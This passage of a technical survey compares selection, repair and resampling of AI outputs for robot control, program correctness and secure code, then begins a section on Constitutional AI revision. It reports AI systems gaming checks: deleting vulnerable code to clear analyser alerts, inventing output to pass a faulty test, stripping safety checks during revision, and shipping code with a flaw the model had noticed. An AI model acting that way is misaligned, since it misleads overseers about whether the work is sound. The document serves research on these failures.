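Drawing more candidates can lower success, so it doesn't replace looking ahead. On the can task with a moving obstacle, success was 87 percent with two candidates and 89 percent with four, but 77 percent with 32, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a chunk that the critic overrates. For the wheeled robot, drawing 1,024 candidates reduced CAST's success to 14 percent because its critic had learned nothing about the blocked zone.

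The choice of fallback also matters. In a test where a pedestrian crossed the robot's path, the usual fallback edited a sample even if the result still failed the safety check. Replacing it with a braking motion that had already passed the check raised CAST's joint success from 60 to 81 percent. The change did not reduce contacts with the pedestrian, which happened after the robot had stopped.

All the CAST tests were in simulation. For the wheeled robot and the quadrotor, the controller had an exact model of how the machine moved. When the wheeled robot's actuators were 30 percent weaker than in the model, the success rate fell to 65 percent for CAST and to about 90 percent with either viability check. On the can task, the viability check ran on a copy of the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have.

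### Switching between plans

Selection has its own coherence problem, because a policy that draws new candidates at every decision may switch routes partway. A cart that could pass a pillar on either side might start left, turn right, then turn left again and hit it, even though each chunk of actions would have been sensible if the cart had followed it to the end.

Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, give the example of a robot learning from both left-handed and right-handed people how to catch a moving trolley. If it samples again at every step, it wavers between the two styles. Executing long chunks of actions without replanning keeps it consistent but makes it slow to react when the trolley moves unexpectedly. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* points out that longer chunks are also harder to sample, because every step has to be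 valid.

Liu and colleagues solve this with selection. At every step, their method samples several chunks and favours those that agree with the plan from the previous step, and that resemble a strong policy's output and differ from a weaker one's. This improved existing policies' performance by more than 32 percent in relative terms.

If the old plan passes a pillar on the left and the new plan passes it on the right, averaging them sends the robot straight into the pillar. In *SEAM*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested averaging with π0.5 on LIBERO-10. The policy planned 50 actions at a time and executed 10, so successive plans overlapped. Averaging the overlapping parts gave the smoothest motion of all the methods tested, but task success fell from 94.8 to 82.7 percent.

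The paper's own method adjusts the new chunk while the policy is generating it. After each of ten generation steps, it moves the first 20 actions slightly towards the unexecuted part of the previous chunk. This made the motion 28 percent less jerky where chunks meet, with a success rate of 95.7 percent. The policy succeeded almost as often without it, so on these tasks switching plans mostly made the motion rougher rather than causing failures.

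*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) holds fixed the actions that the robot will execute before the next chunk of actions is ready, then has the policy generate the rest of that chunk to match them. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning robot system, uses a gentler version of this method and calls the result "mode stickiness".

Keeping to the old plan can be dangerous if a person steps into the robot's path. A system that certifies candidates first can discard the unsafe ones and then choose the safe one closest to the old plan. If every safe candidate takes a different route from the old plan, the robot may need to brake before it switches.

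### Steering with a verifier

A verifier can also keep a robot on the route where its policy is most reliable. In *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers*, Attarian, Vyse and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated agent that had to pass through either a wide or a narrow gap in a wall. The demonstrations used both gaps equally often. With small random disturbances, the policy succeeded 59 percent of the time, and most failures happened at the narrow gap. Attarian and colleagues trained a classifier on the policy's own successes and failures, then used it to choose the best of 30 actions at each step. The agent then usually took the wide gap and succeeded 90 percent of the time.

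They also tested the approach on five tasks with a real two-armed robot, including stacking cups and putting a cap on a pen. After training on only 60 runs per task, the verifier chose among ten candidates at each decision. Success rates rose by 25 to 80 percentage points in 20 trials per task. The tests did not measure safety.

The method needs varied candidates, but some single-task policies became almost deterministic with full training. Attarian and colleagues therefore stopped training early in the simulated single-task experiments, which left weaker policies with more room for improvement.

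The system can also use the same verifier to edit an action instead of selecting one. This approach, called guidance, repeatedly changes the action during generation in the direction that raises the verifier's score, so it can produce a better action than any in a small batch of candidates. On 11 simulated tasks where π0.5 succeeded 25.5 percent of the time on average, selection raised the success rate to 56.3 percent and guidance raised it to 75.3 percent.

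Guidance also depends more on the verifier than selection does. When Attarian and colleagues used a classifier trained on a different policy's runs, success on a task that involved passing a hammer between two arms fell from 56.6 to 13.6 percent with guidance. With selection it was 54.3 percent, because even a poor verifier could choose only among motions that the policy had proposed.

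## Code: repairing a failed program or sampling again

A system can test a program in isolation before using it and, if it fails, either repair it or sample a new one. A failed program is often nearly right, which favours repair. But if the program takes the wrong approach, a model that sees it may keep that approach and change only a detail, so sampling again may work better.

### Why a single attempt is the wrong baseline

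A fair test compares repair with fresh samples that use the same amount of compute. Repair almost always looks good next to a single attempt, because any second try helps. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6 percent of a set of short Python problems on its first attempt. Up to eight rounds of repair, with the test results in the prompt, raised this to 68.8 percent, but up to eight fresh samples without feedback raised it to 74.9 percent.

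The usual measure for fresh samples is **pass@k**, the probability that at least one of k independent programs passes all the tests. For a single problem, it follows the availability formula, with "passes the tests" in place of "is safe". Researchers average this probability over all problems.

To put repair on the same scale, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, define a **repair tree**. The task is the root, the first drafts branch from it, and the repairs branch from each failed draft. In the simplest version, the model explains the fault and writes the correction in one step. A tree with d drafts and r repairs of each contains

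```
d + d × r
```

programs, so its success rate should be compared with pass@k for that number of fresh draws.

Olausson and colleagues ran this comparison with GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, a collection of interview and competition exercises. Ten drafts with one repair each make 20 programs, and this approach succeeded 1.05 times as often as 20 fresh draws. Two drafts with ten repairs each make 22 programs, and this succeeded only 0.97 times as often as 22 fresh draws. They attribute the difference to the number of drafts, since having more makes it likelier that one is close to a correct program. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the experiment shows that the same model can gain or lose from repair depending on how the system divides its budget between drafts and repairs.

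### Feedback quality as the limit on repair

Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models could correct a fault but couldn't identify it. They tested this by having one model diagnose the fault and another write the repair. When Code Llama, a small open model, used its own diagnoses on the HumanEval benchmark, 9.1 percent of its repairs passed. This rose to 20.1 percent with diagnoses from GPT-3.5 and 39.3 percent with diagnoses from GPT-4.

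GPT-4 repaired programs more successfully when humans explained the faults. Sixteen programmers wrote explanations for 40 failed programs. For each one, they could see the error message and two of GPT-4's own explanations. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3 percent of the time with its own explanations and 52.6 percent with the human ones. Of 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and 7 of the humans' were obviously wrong.

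In one of these cases, a program had to name the election candidate with more votes than any other. The faulty version required more than half the votes, so it declared a runoff when the leader had 4 votes out of 11. GPT-4's diagnosis was that the program should also accept exactly half, but it would still have declared a runoff with that change.

### Blind retries against informed ones

A repair prompt usually contains both the failed program and the test results, so a simple comparison can't separate their effects. Verma separated them by testing four kinds of retry on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python problems. The tests used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with every retry at temperature 0.8. The table gives the share of problems solved after up to eight retries.

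| What the retry prompt adds to the task | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The notice in the second row acts as a placebo because it looks like feedback but contains nothing useful. Verma found no statistically significant advantage for real test output over this placebo. Seeing the failed program lowered the two smaller models' scores by 6 to 7 points. At 7 billion parameters, blind resampling and the best repair method were statistically tied. Blind resampling produced the fewest output tokens at every model size.

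### Anchoring

Verma attributes the loss to **anchoring**, a model's tendency to stay close to an earlier attempt in its prompt. When the prompt included the old program, 33 to 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14 percent with blind resampling.

Longer prompts don't seem to be the cause. Verma added two solved examples from other problems to the prompt, which made no measurable difference. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found the same with a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved about 62 percent of a set of competition problems, and about 63 percent with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before the question. When the prompt contained the model's own earlier answers instead, it reasoned for much less time and wrote more similar programs.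 In a smaller model, Gu and colleagues also found attention patterns typical of copying, whether the earlier answers were right or wrong.

The same behavior appears in agents, which are models that act through software tools. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), agents built on small models tended to repeat a tool call that had just failed, and removing the failed call from the record helped.

Anchoring should do less harm when the first attempt is better, and Verma's results fit this. Across six model configurations, the loss from seeing the failed program shrank from 13.8 points for the weakest model to 1.9 for the strongest. Part of the decline arises because a stronger model fails fewer problems, which leaves fewer to repair. As a share of the problems failed on the first attempt, the loss was about 17 percent for both the weakest model and the 3-billion-parameter model, although the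 latter solved three times as many problems at first. Only the two largest models did clearly better on this measure, at about 11 and 7 percent.

Good information can offset anchoring. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, took 290 cases in which a very small model had already failed a problem eight times, and gave each method four more tries:

- Fresh draws solved 26 cases.
- Showing the model only its failed code solved 8.
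- Showing the code with generic remarks, laid out like test results, solved 11.
- Showing the code with facts from actually running it solved 26.

Here, unlike in Verma's experiment, the content of the feedback mattered, perhaps because the problems were harder. Real facts worked better than generic remarks, but the evidence is shaky because this result reversed in a small separate sample. Even at its best, repair did only as well as sampling again.

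Gu and colleagues reached a similar result with better tests. When the model received errors from only the few public tests, repair often stopped too early, because a program could pass those tests and still fail the hidden ones. With errors from the full set, repair caught up with fresh sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### A study with the opposite result

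In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) found that repair matched or beat resampling for three of four models, and that it used 11 to 54 percent fewer tokens. Each method had up to five attempts at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval. The last column of the table, which is not from Arimbur's paper, estimates how many tokens resampling would have used if it had stopped at the first program that passed, as repair did.

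| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by resampling | Repair tokens | Resampling tokens | Resampling tokens with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 | about 101,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 | about 101,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 | about 66,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 | about 78,000 |

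The difference in tokens appears to arise because the resampling totals cover five draws for every problem, including those that the first draw solved. Llama 3.3 70B solved 136 problems with its first draft. If a random first draw did as well, early stopping would need at most 136 + 28 × 5 = 276 draws instead of 820. On this estimate, resampling would have used fewer tokens than repair for all four models. Verma let both methods stop early, and resampling used fewer tokens there too.

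Repair solved four more problems than resampling with Llama 3.3 70B and six more with Scout. Cost doesn't explain these differences, but they are small, and Arimbur ran no significance tests.

Model strength most likely explains any real difference between the two studies. Repair and resampling tied with Verma's largest model, which had 7 billion parameters. Resampling did slightly better with Arimbur's smallest, which had 8 billion, so the studies agree where their models are similar. Stronger models may also benefit more from a diagnosis. Asking the model to reason about the error before correcting it added 5.5 points to the gain from repair for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model, although results varied by a few points between runs.

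A model that is good at writing programs isn't necessarily good at repairing them. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), extra training on code generation improved generation but not repair, and often made repair worse.

**Decoding temperature** also differed between Arimbur's two methods. Repair ran at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, while resampling ran at 0.8. Temperature 0 may have given repair better first drafts, but it can also trap repair in a loop. Arimbur's prompt contained only the task, the latest program and its error, so if the model returns a program unchanged, it gets the same prompt again and, apart from small variations in the service, gives the same answer. The temperature difference could therefore have favored either method, and Arimbur notes that a fair test would use random sampling for both.

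**Error type** affects how much the feedback reveals. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, models repaired about 77 percent of errors from undefined names, 66 percent of syntax errors and 45 percent of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives a wrong answer. Feedback on an undefined name identifies the faulty word, while a wrong answer may come from any part of the logic. A mix of easier errors would favour repair, but Verma doesn't break the results down by type. Arimbur doesn't report how often a fresh draw would have avoided each kind of error, and a slip in a name may be as easy to avoid by sampling again as it is to repair.

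### Frontier models and harder tasks

Two studies from 2026 cover much stronger models, and their results differ. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each method had five attempts per task. In sequential refinement, the agent began each new attempt in a clean workspace with a written report on the previous attempt.

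| Method | Solved when the agent had test results | Solved without test results |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent attempts | 82.0% | 72.3% |
| Sequential refinement | 87.1% | 69.3% |

A single attempt solved about 68 percent of the tasks. When the agent had test results, refinement did better than independent attempts for all three models, and it still did better when Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 ten attempts. Without test results, the agent had to judge its own work, and refinement did worse than independent attempts for all three. The comparison counts attempts rather than tokens, so it doesn't show which method uses fewer tokens.

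*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It compared one long attempt, in which the agent could revise and resubmit its work, with ten shorter attempts that split the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 67.3 to 70.1 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software projects, and from 65.7 to 72.0 percent on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. The short attempts did better only when the total budget was close to the maximum, because each one needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and Opus 4.6 did better on Terminal-Bench with one long attempt.

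The two studies differ in what the agent carries forward. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, the agent continues a long attempt in the same workspace, with all its earlier decisions. Wang and colleagues discard the workspace and keep the diagnosis, which may preserve the useful information while reducing the influence of earlier decisions.

Other work on agents suggests that some parts of a failed attempt are more useful than others. *PAUSE* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new plan for each of 223 failed attempts at software tasks. The agent then either resumed from the point just before its first edit, keeping what it had learned about the code, or started again with the same plan. Resuming fixed 79 failures and restarting fixed 81, but restarting took twice as many model calls and 22 percent more tokens. Keeping the earlier investigation therefore saved work without making success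 more likely. Resuming without a new plan fixed only 9 failures.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), written summaries of an abandoned run tended to make the next run repeat the same faulty reasoning. Passing on only the edited files, which the new run could use or ignore, worked better than starting from scratch. In a small experiment in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), with 20 attempts per condition, clearing the agent's context alone changed how it failed but not how often it succeeded.

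None of these studies repeats Verma's four conditions on a frontier model, so it is still unknown how much anchoring lowers the strongest models' performance. The newest models in the two direct comparisons date from February and March 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

### From passing tests to being safe

The equal-budget comparison between repairing and resampling applies unchanged to safety. A developer who finds that revision removes a third of the flaws in flagged programs should also check how many flaws sampling new programs would have removed. The advice to try several different drafts before repairing any one of them probably applies too.

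The success of blind resampling may not carry over to insecure programs. It works in these experiments because another draw often passes. Most of the insecure programs in the study by Rahman and colleagues had no secure alternative in their batch, so drawing again would rarely have helped. Anchoring on the original program could even be useful there. If the program works except for one insecure line, and the feedback identifies that line, a model that stays close to the original is less likely to break the rest.

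Feedback from tests is harder to get for safety, because security rarely comes with a complete set of tests. In the coding benchmarks, the tests define success, so a failed test reliably indicates a fault, and a program that passes them all counts as correct. An agent that has to judge the safety of its own code is closer to the condition without test results, where Wang and colleagues found that refinement scored only about one point higher than a single attempt.

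Functional tests can also miss a flaw, in which case the system neither repairs the program nor samples again. If the tests for the bank-balance program use only ordinary names, the flawed first draft passes and the system releases it.

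## Secure code: removing vulnerabilities without breaking the program

Current models often write code that, like the bank-balance program, passes its functional tests but is open to attack. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 173 programming tasks to six open-weight models and ran functional and security tests on the results. Of the programs that passed the functional tests, 13 to 36 percent failed a security test on the CWEval benchmark and 43 to 61 percent on SecCodeBench, depending on the model.

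The goal is therefore **joint success**, which means that the same program works and is secure. Joint success can't be calculated from separate scores for working and secure programs. If 80 percent of a model's programs work and 70 percent are secure, joint success could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent.

Asking a model for secure code can make more of its programs secure but fewer of them work. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on 48 tasks. When the prompt asked for secure as well as working code, the share of secure programs rose from 87.1 to 91.2 percent, but the share that worked fell from 94.2 to 88.8 percent. The share that were both secure and working rose only from 86.7 to 87.9 percent.

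### One alert and several ways to clear it

A static analyser can find the flaw in the bank-balance program by tracing what the visitor types to the line that runs the query. If the typed text becomes part of the query itself, the analyser raises an alert that gives the line and the type of weakness. Analysers usually identify the type by its number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws, where SQL injection is CWE-89. A model that receives the alert and the program can then switch to a placeholder:

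```
cursor.execute("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The analyser runs again and raises no alert. But other edits can also stop the attack or clear the alert:

| Version | Works for Tom | Works for O'Brien | Stops the attack | Clears the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | No | No |
| Placeholder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reject names with apostrophes, then build the query as before | Yes | No | Yes | No |
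| Delete the query and return nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The analyser can't distinguish a fix that uses a placeholder in the query from one that deletes the query. Functional tests can, but they will catch a fix that rejects apostrophes only if they include a customer name with one, such as O'Brien.

Even the placeholder version may be insecure. If any visitor can type any name, Tom's neighbour can read Tom's balance without attacking the database. The program doesn't check who is asking, and Rahman and colleagues note that a missing check often leaves no pattern for an analyser's rule to match.

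### Repair by deletion

Real systems do produce the version with the deleted query. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested four methods for making generated code more secure. One of them, PromSec, is a repair loop. When an analyser raises an alert, a separate model alters the program to remove the weakness. The language model then turns the altered program into a new prompt and generates code again from it.

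Dai and colleagues used 1,140 Python tasks with functional tests and counted a program as secure if none of three analysers raised an alert. A small DeepSeek model wrote 146 programs that worked but were insecure by this measure. PromSec turned 63 of them into programs that were secure but broken, and in 58 of those 63 it had simply removed the vulnerable code.

With GPT-3.5, PromSec raised the share of programs that passed the analyser Bandit from 75 to 85 percent. But the share that passed all functional tests fell from 51 to 32 percent, and the share that passed both Bandit and the functional tests fell from 32 to 24 percent.

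Methods other than repair also delete code. Two of the other three retrain the model and the third changes how it chooses each token, yet removed code accounted for 60 to 75 percent of their secure but broken programs too. An empty function has no vulnerabilities, so any method designed only to avoid alerts can succeed by producing less code. The models in this study are old, and stronger ones may delete less. *RESCUE* (2025) similarly reports that a method called INDICT had a higher security rate than the paper's own method but the lowest functional pass rate of all those compared.

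Analysers also make many ordinary mistakes. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had reviewers label 1,080 programs that GPT-4o had written and then revised using its own critiques. Of these programs, 39 percent still had the weakness that the task was designed to provoke. The analyser CodeQL found 34 percent of the flawed programs, and Semgrep, another analyser, found 54 percent. Only 52 percent of the programs that Semgrep flagged had the flaw, not much more than the 39 percent among all the programs. A repair loop based on Semgrep would have left almost half of the flawed programs unchanged and edited about a third of the sound ones.

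### When more revision makes code less secure

*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) found that repeated revision improved security. Five models wrote programs for 1,404 prompts in eight programming languages, then revised them over three rounds. In each round, the models received their earlier attempts, the weaknesses that a static analyser had found, and an instruction to prefer small, targeted changes. The average share of programs that the analyser rated secure rose from 70.7 to 79.4 percent, with gains of 6.00, 1.66 and 1.03 percentage points in successive rounds.

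Some revisions also made secure programs insecure, at a rate of around 1 to 2 percent in the later rounds. This could happen because the loop kept revising programs that had already passed. Datta and colleagues recommend one round by default and further rounds only for programs that still fail.

The same analyser provided both the feedback and the final score, and the study had no functional tests. Some of the gain may therefore come from programs that lost a feature or that kept the flaw in a form the analyser misses.

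Two other studies found that revision can reduce security. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with ten C and Java programs that had passed several analysers and an expert review. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row, with no person or tool correcting it between rounds. It did this for each of four kinds of request, producing 400 programs with 387 distinct vulnerabilities. The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities after the first round and 6.2 in the last three rounds.

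*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment with 24 Python and Java programs. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four goals, giving 96 chains of revisions. In 43.7 percent of the chains, Semgrep raised more alerts at the end than at the start.

| Goal of the revision | Vulnerabilities found by Shukla and colleagues | Chains that ended with more alerts in Chen and colleagues' study |
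|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Improve performance | 124 | 38.2% |
| "Improve" the code, with no stated goal | 67 | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 | 28.6% |

The percentages are approximate at best. An even split would give each goal 24 chains, and none of the four figures corresponds to a whole number of chains out of 24.

Both studies show that the goal given to the model affects the security of the revised code. New features need new code, which can contain new flaws, while a request for speed encourages the model to drop safety checks. In one of Shukla and colleagues' cases, GPT-4o removed a bounds check in the first round to make a memory function faster. Another case began with a database function that correctly used parameters, which is the repair that the bank-balance program needs. GPT-4o was asked only to improve the function, but it had removed the parameters by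 round 2 and was joining strings into queries by round 4.

Asking for security reduces this damage, but without an outside check, the model isn't given a specific flaw to fix. The request calls for a change even when the program has no known flaw. GPT-4o often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions, or added layers of encryption and validation that didn't fit together. Only 27 percent of the security-focused revisions improved security on balance, mostly in the first three rounds. In Datta and colleagues' loop, by contrast, the analyser identified the type of weakness for the model to remove.

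A model can identify a vulnerability in its reasoning and still leave it in the code. Han and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3.6 had to write a program that builds a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied prefix. Its reasoning listed `#` and `?` as characters that would make a prefix invalid, but its draft checked only for slashes and empty text. The model reviewed the draft, accepted the check as sufficient and returned the code. With the prefix `evil.com#`, the program sends its request to the attacker's site.

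The starting points differed too. Shukla and colleagues began with secure programs, which had no known flaws to remove, while about 29 percent of the programs in Datta and colleagues' study were insecure at first. No study varied the starting point, the goal and the feedback separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

An outside check helps only with the flaws it covers. In a further experiment with GPT-5-Nano, Chen and colleagues rejected every revision that added a Semgrep alert, and the share of chains that ended with more serious alerts fell from 11.5 percent to zero. But a separate language-model reviewer looked for security problems outside Semgrep's rules and found more of them at the end than at the start in 20 chains (20.8 percent) with the check, compared with 12 (12.5 percent) without it. With counts this small, the increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign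 that the check reduced these problems.

In one case, when asked to simplify the code, the model deleted a function that validated the visitor's input before a database query. The query still used a placeholder, so Semgrep raised no alert. How much this weakened the program depends on what the deleted function checked.

Chen and colleagues' system first lists a program's safeguards, such as validation functions and parameterised queries, and rejects any revision that removes an important one. It also runs functional tests and limits the size of each edit. Only 2 of 96 chains ended with more hidden problems, but the system completed just 77 percent of the requested changes.

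### Correcting the program while the model writes it

A repair loop that waits for a complete program may have to regenerate all of it after each alert. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, run the analyser during generation instead. Their method, called Steering, works as follows:

1. Semgrep checks the unfinished program each time the model completes a line, provided the code so far is valid.
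2. If Semgrep raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
3. The system adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, with an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.
4. The model continues from the cut. If the same alert returns, the system starts the program again from the beginning.

Deleting the flagged line should reduce anchoring, because the faulty code is no longer in the model's context. The full restart is for mistakes that begin before that line. For example, a model that has imported an unsafe package tends to use it.

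Lunghi and colleagues tested Steering on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks whose typical solutions trigger alerts. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. A language model judged whether each program worked and was secure. FDSP gives the model an analyser's report on each complete program and tries several fixes, while Self-Refine has the model criticise and rewrite its own program without an analyser.

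| Method | Works | Secure | Joint success | Output tokens compared with one draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1.0× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3× |

Steering came within two points of the best method while using less than a fifth of its tokens. But it took 9.6 times as long as a single draft, compared with 8.0 times for FDSP, because the system had to stop after every line to run the analyser.

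Self-Refine did almost as well without an analyser, so static analysis isn't needed for much of the improvement. The small differences between the three methods also mean little, because two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs as secure or insecure agreed on only 33.

The gains did not extend to the other two models, both from the older Qwen2.5 family. The type of fix seems to explain part of this. Replacing an XML parser with a safer one is a small, local change, while removing `eval` usually requires restructuring the code around it. Of the cases where Semgrep flagged `eval`, DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 and broke none, while the larger Qwen model solved 2 of 63 and broke 23.

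On a second benchmark, SecEvalPlus, between 62 and 87 percent of the working programs were insecure, depending on the model, but the analysers Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6 percent of those. Fixing every alert perfectly would therefore have left more than 94 percent of the insecure programs unchanged.

In the third benchmark, BaxBench, a Semgrep alert contradicted the task. Each program was a web server that had to accept connections from outside its container, but Semgrep has a rule against the setting this requires. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out such alerts before they reach the model.

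Using the same analyser to guide and score a method can greatly overstate its benefit. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues compared four analyser-guided methods with a single draft for each of the three models. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but joint success, measured by the independent judge, rose significantly in only 2.

Han and colleagues intervene even earlier, in the reasoning that many models write before their answer. In the six models they studied, 52 to nearly 100 percent of the final program's lines had already appeared in a draft within the reasoning. SecReason scans this draft and inserts a warning after a suspicious statement, so the model can fix the code before delivering it. On tasks where two models had introduced vulnerabilities without SecReason, joint success rose from below 15 percent to between 73 and 98 percent.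 SecReason matched or beat repair after delivery and used fewer tokens.

This gain is much larger than the one from Steering, but Han and colleagues calibrated the analyser's rules to their corpus and tested only tasks that the models had got wrong. The gain is probably close to the most that such warnings can achieve when the rules cover the relevant flaws.

### Keeping only the repairs that lose nothing

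The system that Al Mamun and Uddin built, SecGent, guides repairs with tests instead of a static analyser:

1. It retrieves the five CWE descriptions most relevant to the task.
2. Before any code exists, a model uses the task and these descriptions to write a functional test and a security test. The system then freezes both tests.
3. The coding model writes a program using the descriptions, without seeing the tests.
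4. If the program fails a test, the coding model receives the error messages and proposes a repair. It can do this twice.
5. The system keeps a repair only if it passes a test that the current program fails and still passes every test that the current program passes.

For the bank-balance program, the last rule would reject the repair that deletes the query, because the original gives Tom's balance and the repair doesn't. But if the functional test checked only Tom's balance, the rule would accept the version that locks out O'Brien.

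Al Mamun and Uddin tested SecGent on CWEval's 119 tasks, using five models that each generated five programs per task, for a total of 2,975 programs. SecGent tried to repair 1,292 of them and kept a repair for 291. The researchers then scored those 291 with CWEval's own tests, which the repair loop had never used. Of these, 71 became jointly successful, 11 lost joint success and 209 did not change on this measure. The net gain was 60 programs, or 2 percent of the 2,975.

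The loop mainly fixed broken programs that the model had written with security in mind, rather than removing vulnerabilities. In 66 of the 71 successes, the first program didn't work, for example because it didn't compile or because a security check rejected valid input. Only 10 repairs improved security without also making a broken program work.

Faulty tests caused most of the regressions. One program had to list the contents of a directory, but its generated test also required the directory's own name. The repair satisfied the test by adding an invented entry to the output, which broke a correct program. In another case, a security test required ten bytes from a buffer that held five. The retention rule can't prevent such errors because it treats the generated tests as correct.

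### Would selection do better?

No published study seems to compare selection with repair for security at an equal budget. Arimbur and the other studies that compared repair with fresh draws measured only correctness. *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures joint success under comparable budgets, but it compares one round of repair with several.

Al Mamun and Uddin's results allow an indirect comparison. They report how often at least one of five plain drafts was jointly successful, which is the highest rate a perfect selector could achieve with those drafts. The table compares this rate with SecGent's for the three models where they also report SecGent's results without repair.

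| Model | One plain draft | Perfect choice from five plain drafts | SecGent before repair | SecGent after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.9% | 63.9% | 72.3% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 54.6% | 64.7% | 65.0% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | 87.4% | 89.4% | 92.1% |

SecGent's first draft, which the model writes with the CWE descriptions in the prompt, succeeded at least as often as a perfect choice from five plain drafts. Repair added only 1.2 to 4.8 points, so most of SecGent's advantage comes from the first draft.

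Selection could also be combined with better prompts. Al Mamun and Uddin tested a simpler method that adds CWE descriptions to the prompt but makes no repairs. With this method, a single draft from Gemma succeeded 67.6 percent of the time, and a perfect selector choosing from five drafts would have succeeded 79.8 percent of the time. A selector that recovered 46 percent of this gap, as SPLASH did in its own test, would gain 5.6 points, slightly more than the 4.8 from repair. The same calculation gives a gain of 7.7 points for Qwen, compared with 1.2 from repair, and 1.5 points for Sonnet, compared with 2.7 from repair.

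These estimates are rough because SPLASH chose among programs that already worked, while a selector here would also have to identify the broken ones. The workload also differs, since selection needs five drafts per task, while SecGent writes one draft, repairs it up to twice, retrieves descriptions and writes tests.

On a few tasks, selection would have failed because no draft both worked and was secure. Claude Code ran five times on each of 48 tasks, and when the prompt asked only for working code, six tasks had no such program in any run. That number fell to four when the prompt also asked for security, and to two with SecGent, which used the same model.

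## Harmful text: self-revision, projection and selection

Tests can check a program, but no test suite can fully check the safety of text such as advice about cleaning products. Systems that check text mostly use a classifier or a language model as the verifier, often the same model that wrote the text. That model can also rewrite its answer, so revision is the obvious way to repair text.

### Critique and revision

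The best-known revision method comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a project at the AI company Anthropic. It started from a language model trained to be helpful but not harmless, and worked as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. The system adds an instruction to point out anything harmful, dangerous, illegal or offensive in the answer, and the model writes a critique.
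3. The system adds an instruction to rewrite the answer without that content, and the model writes a revision.
4. The revision replaces the answer, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.

The instructions came in 16 versions, called principles, and the system picked one at random for each round. Using more principles made the revisions more varied but did not make them less harmful. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the prompt included worked examples of both.

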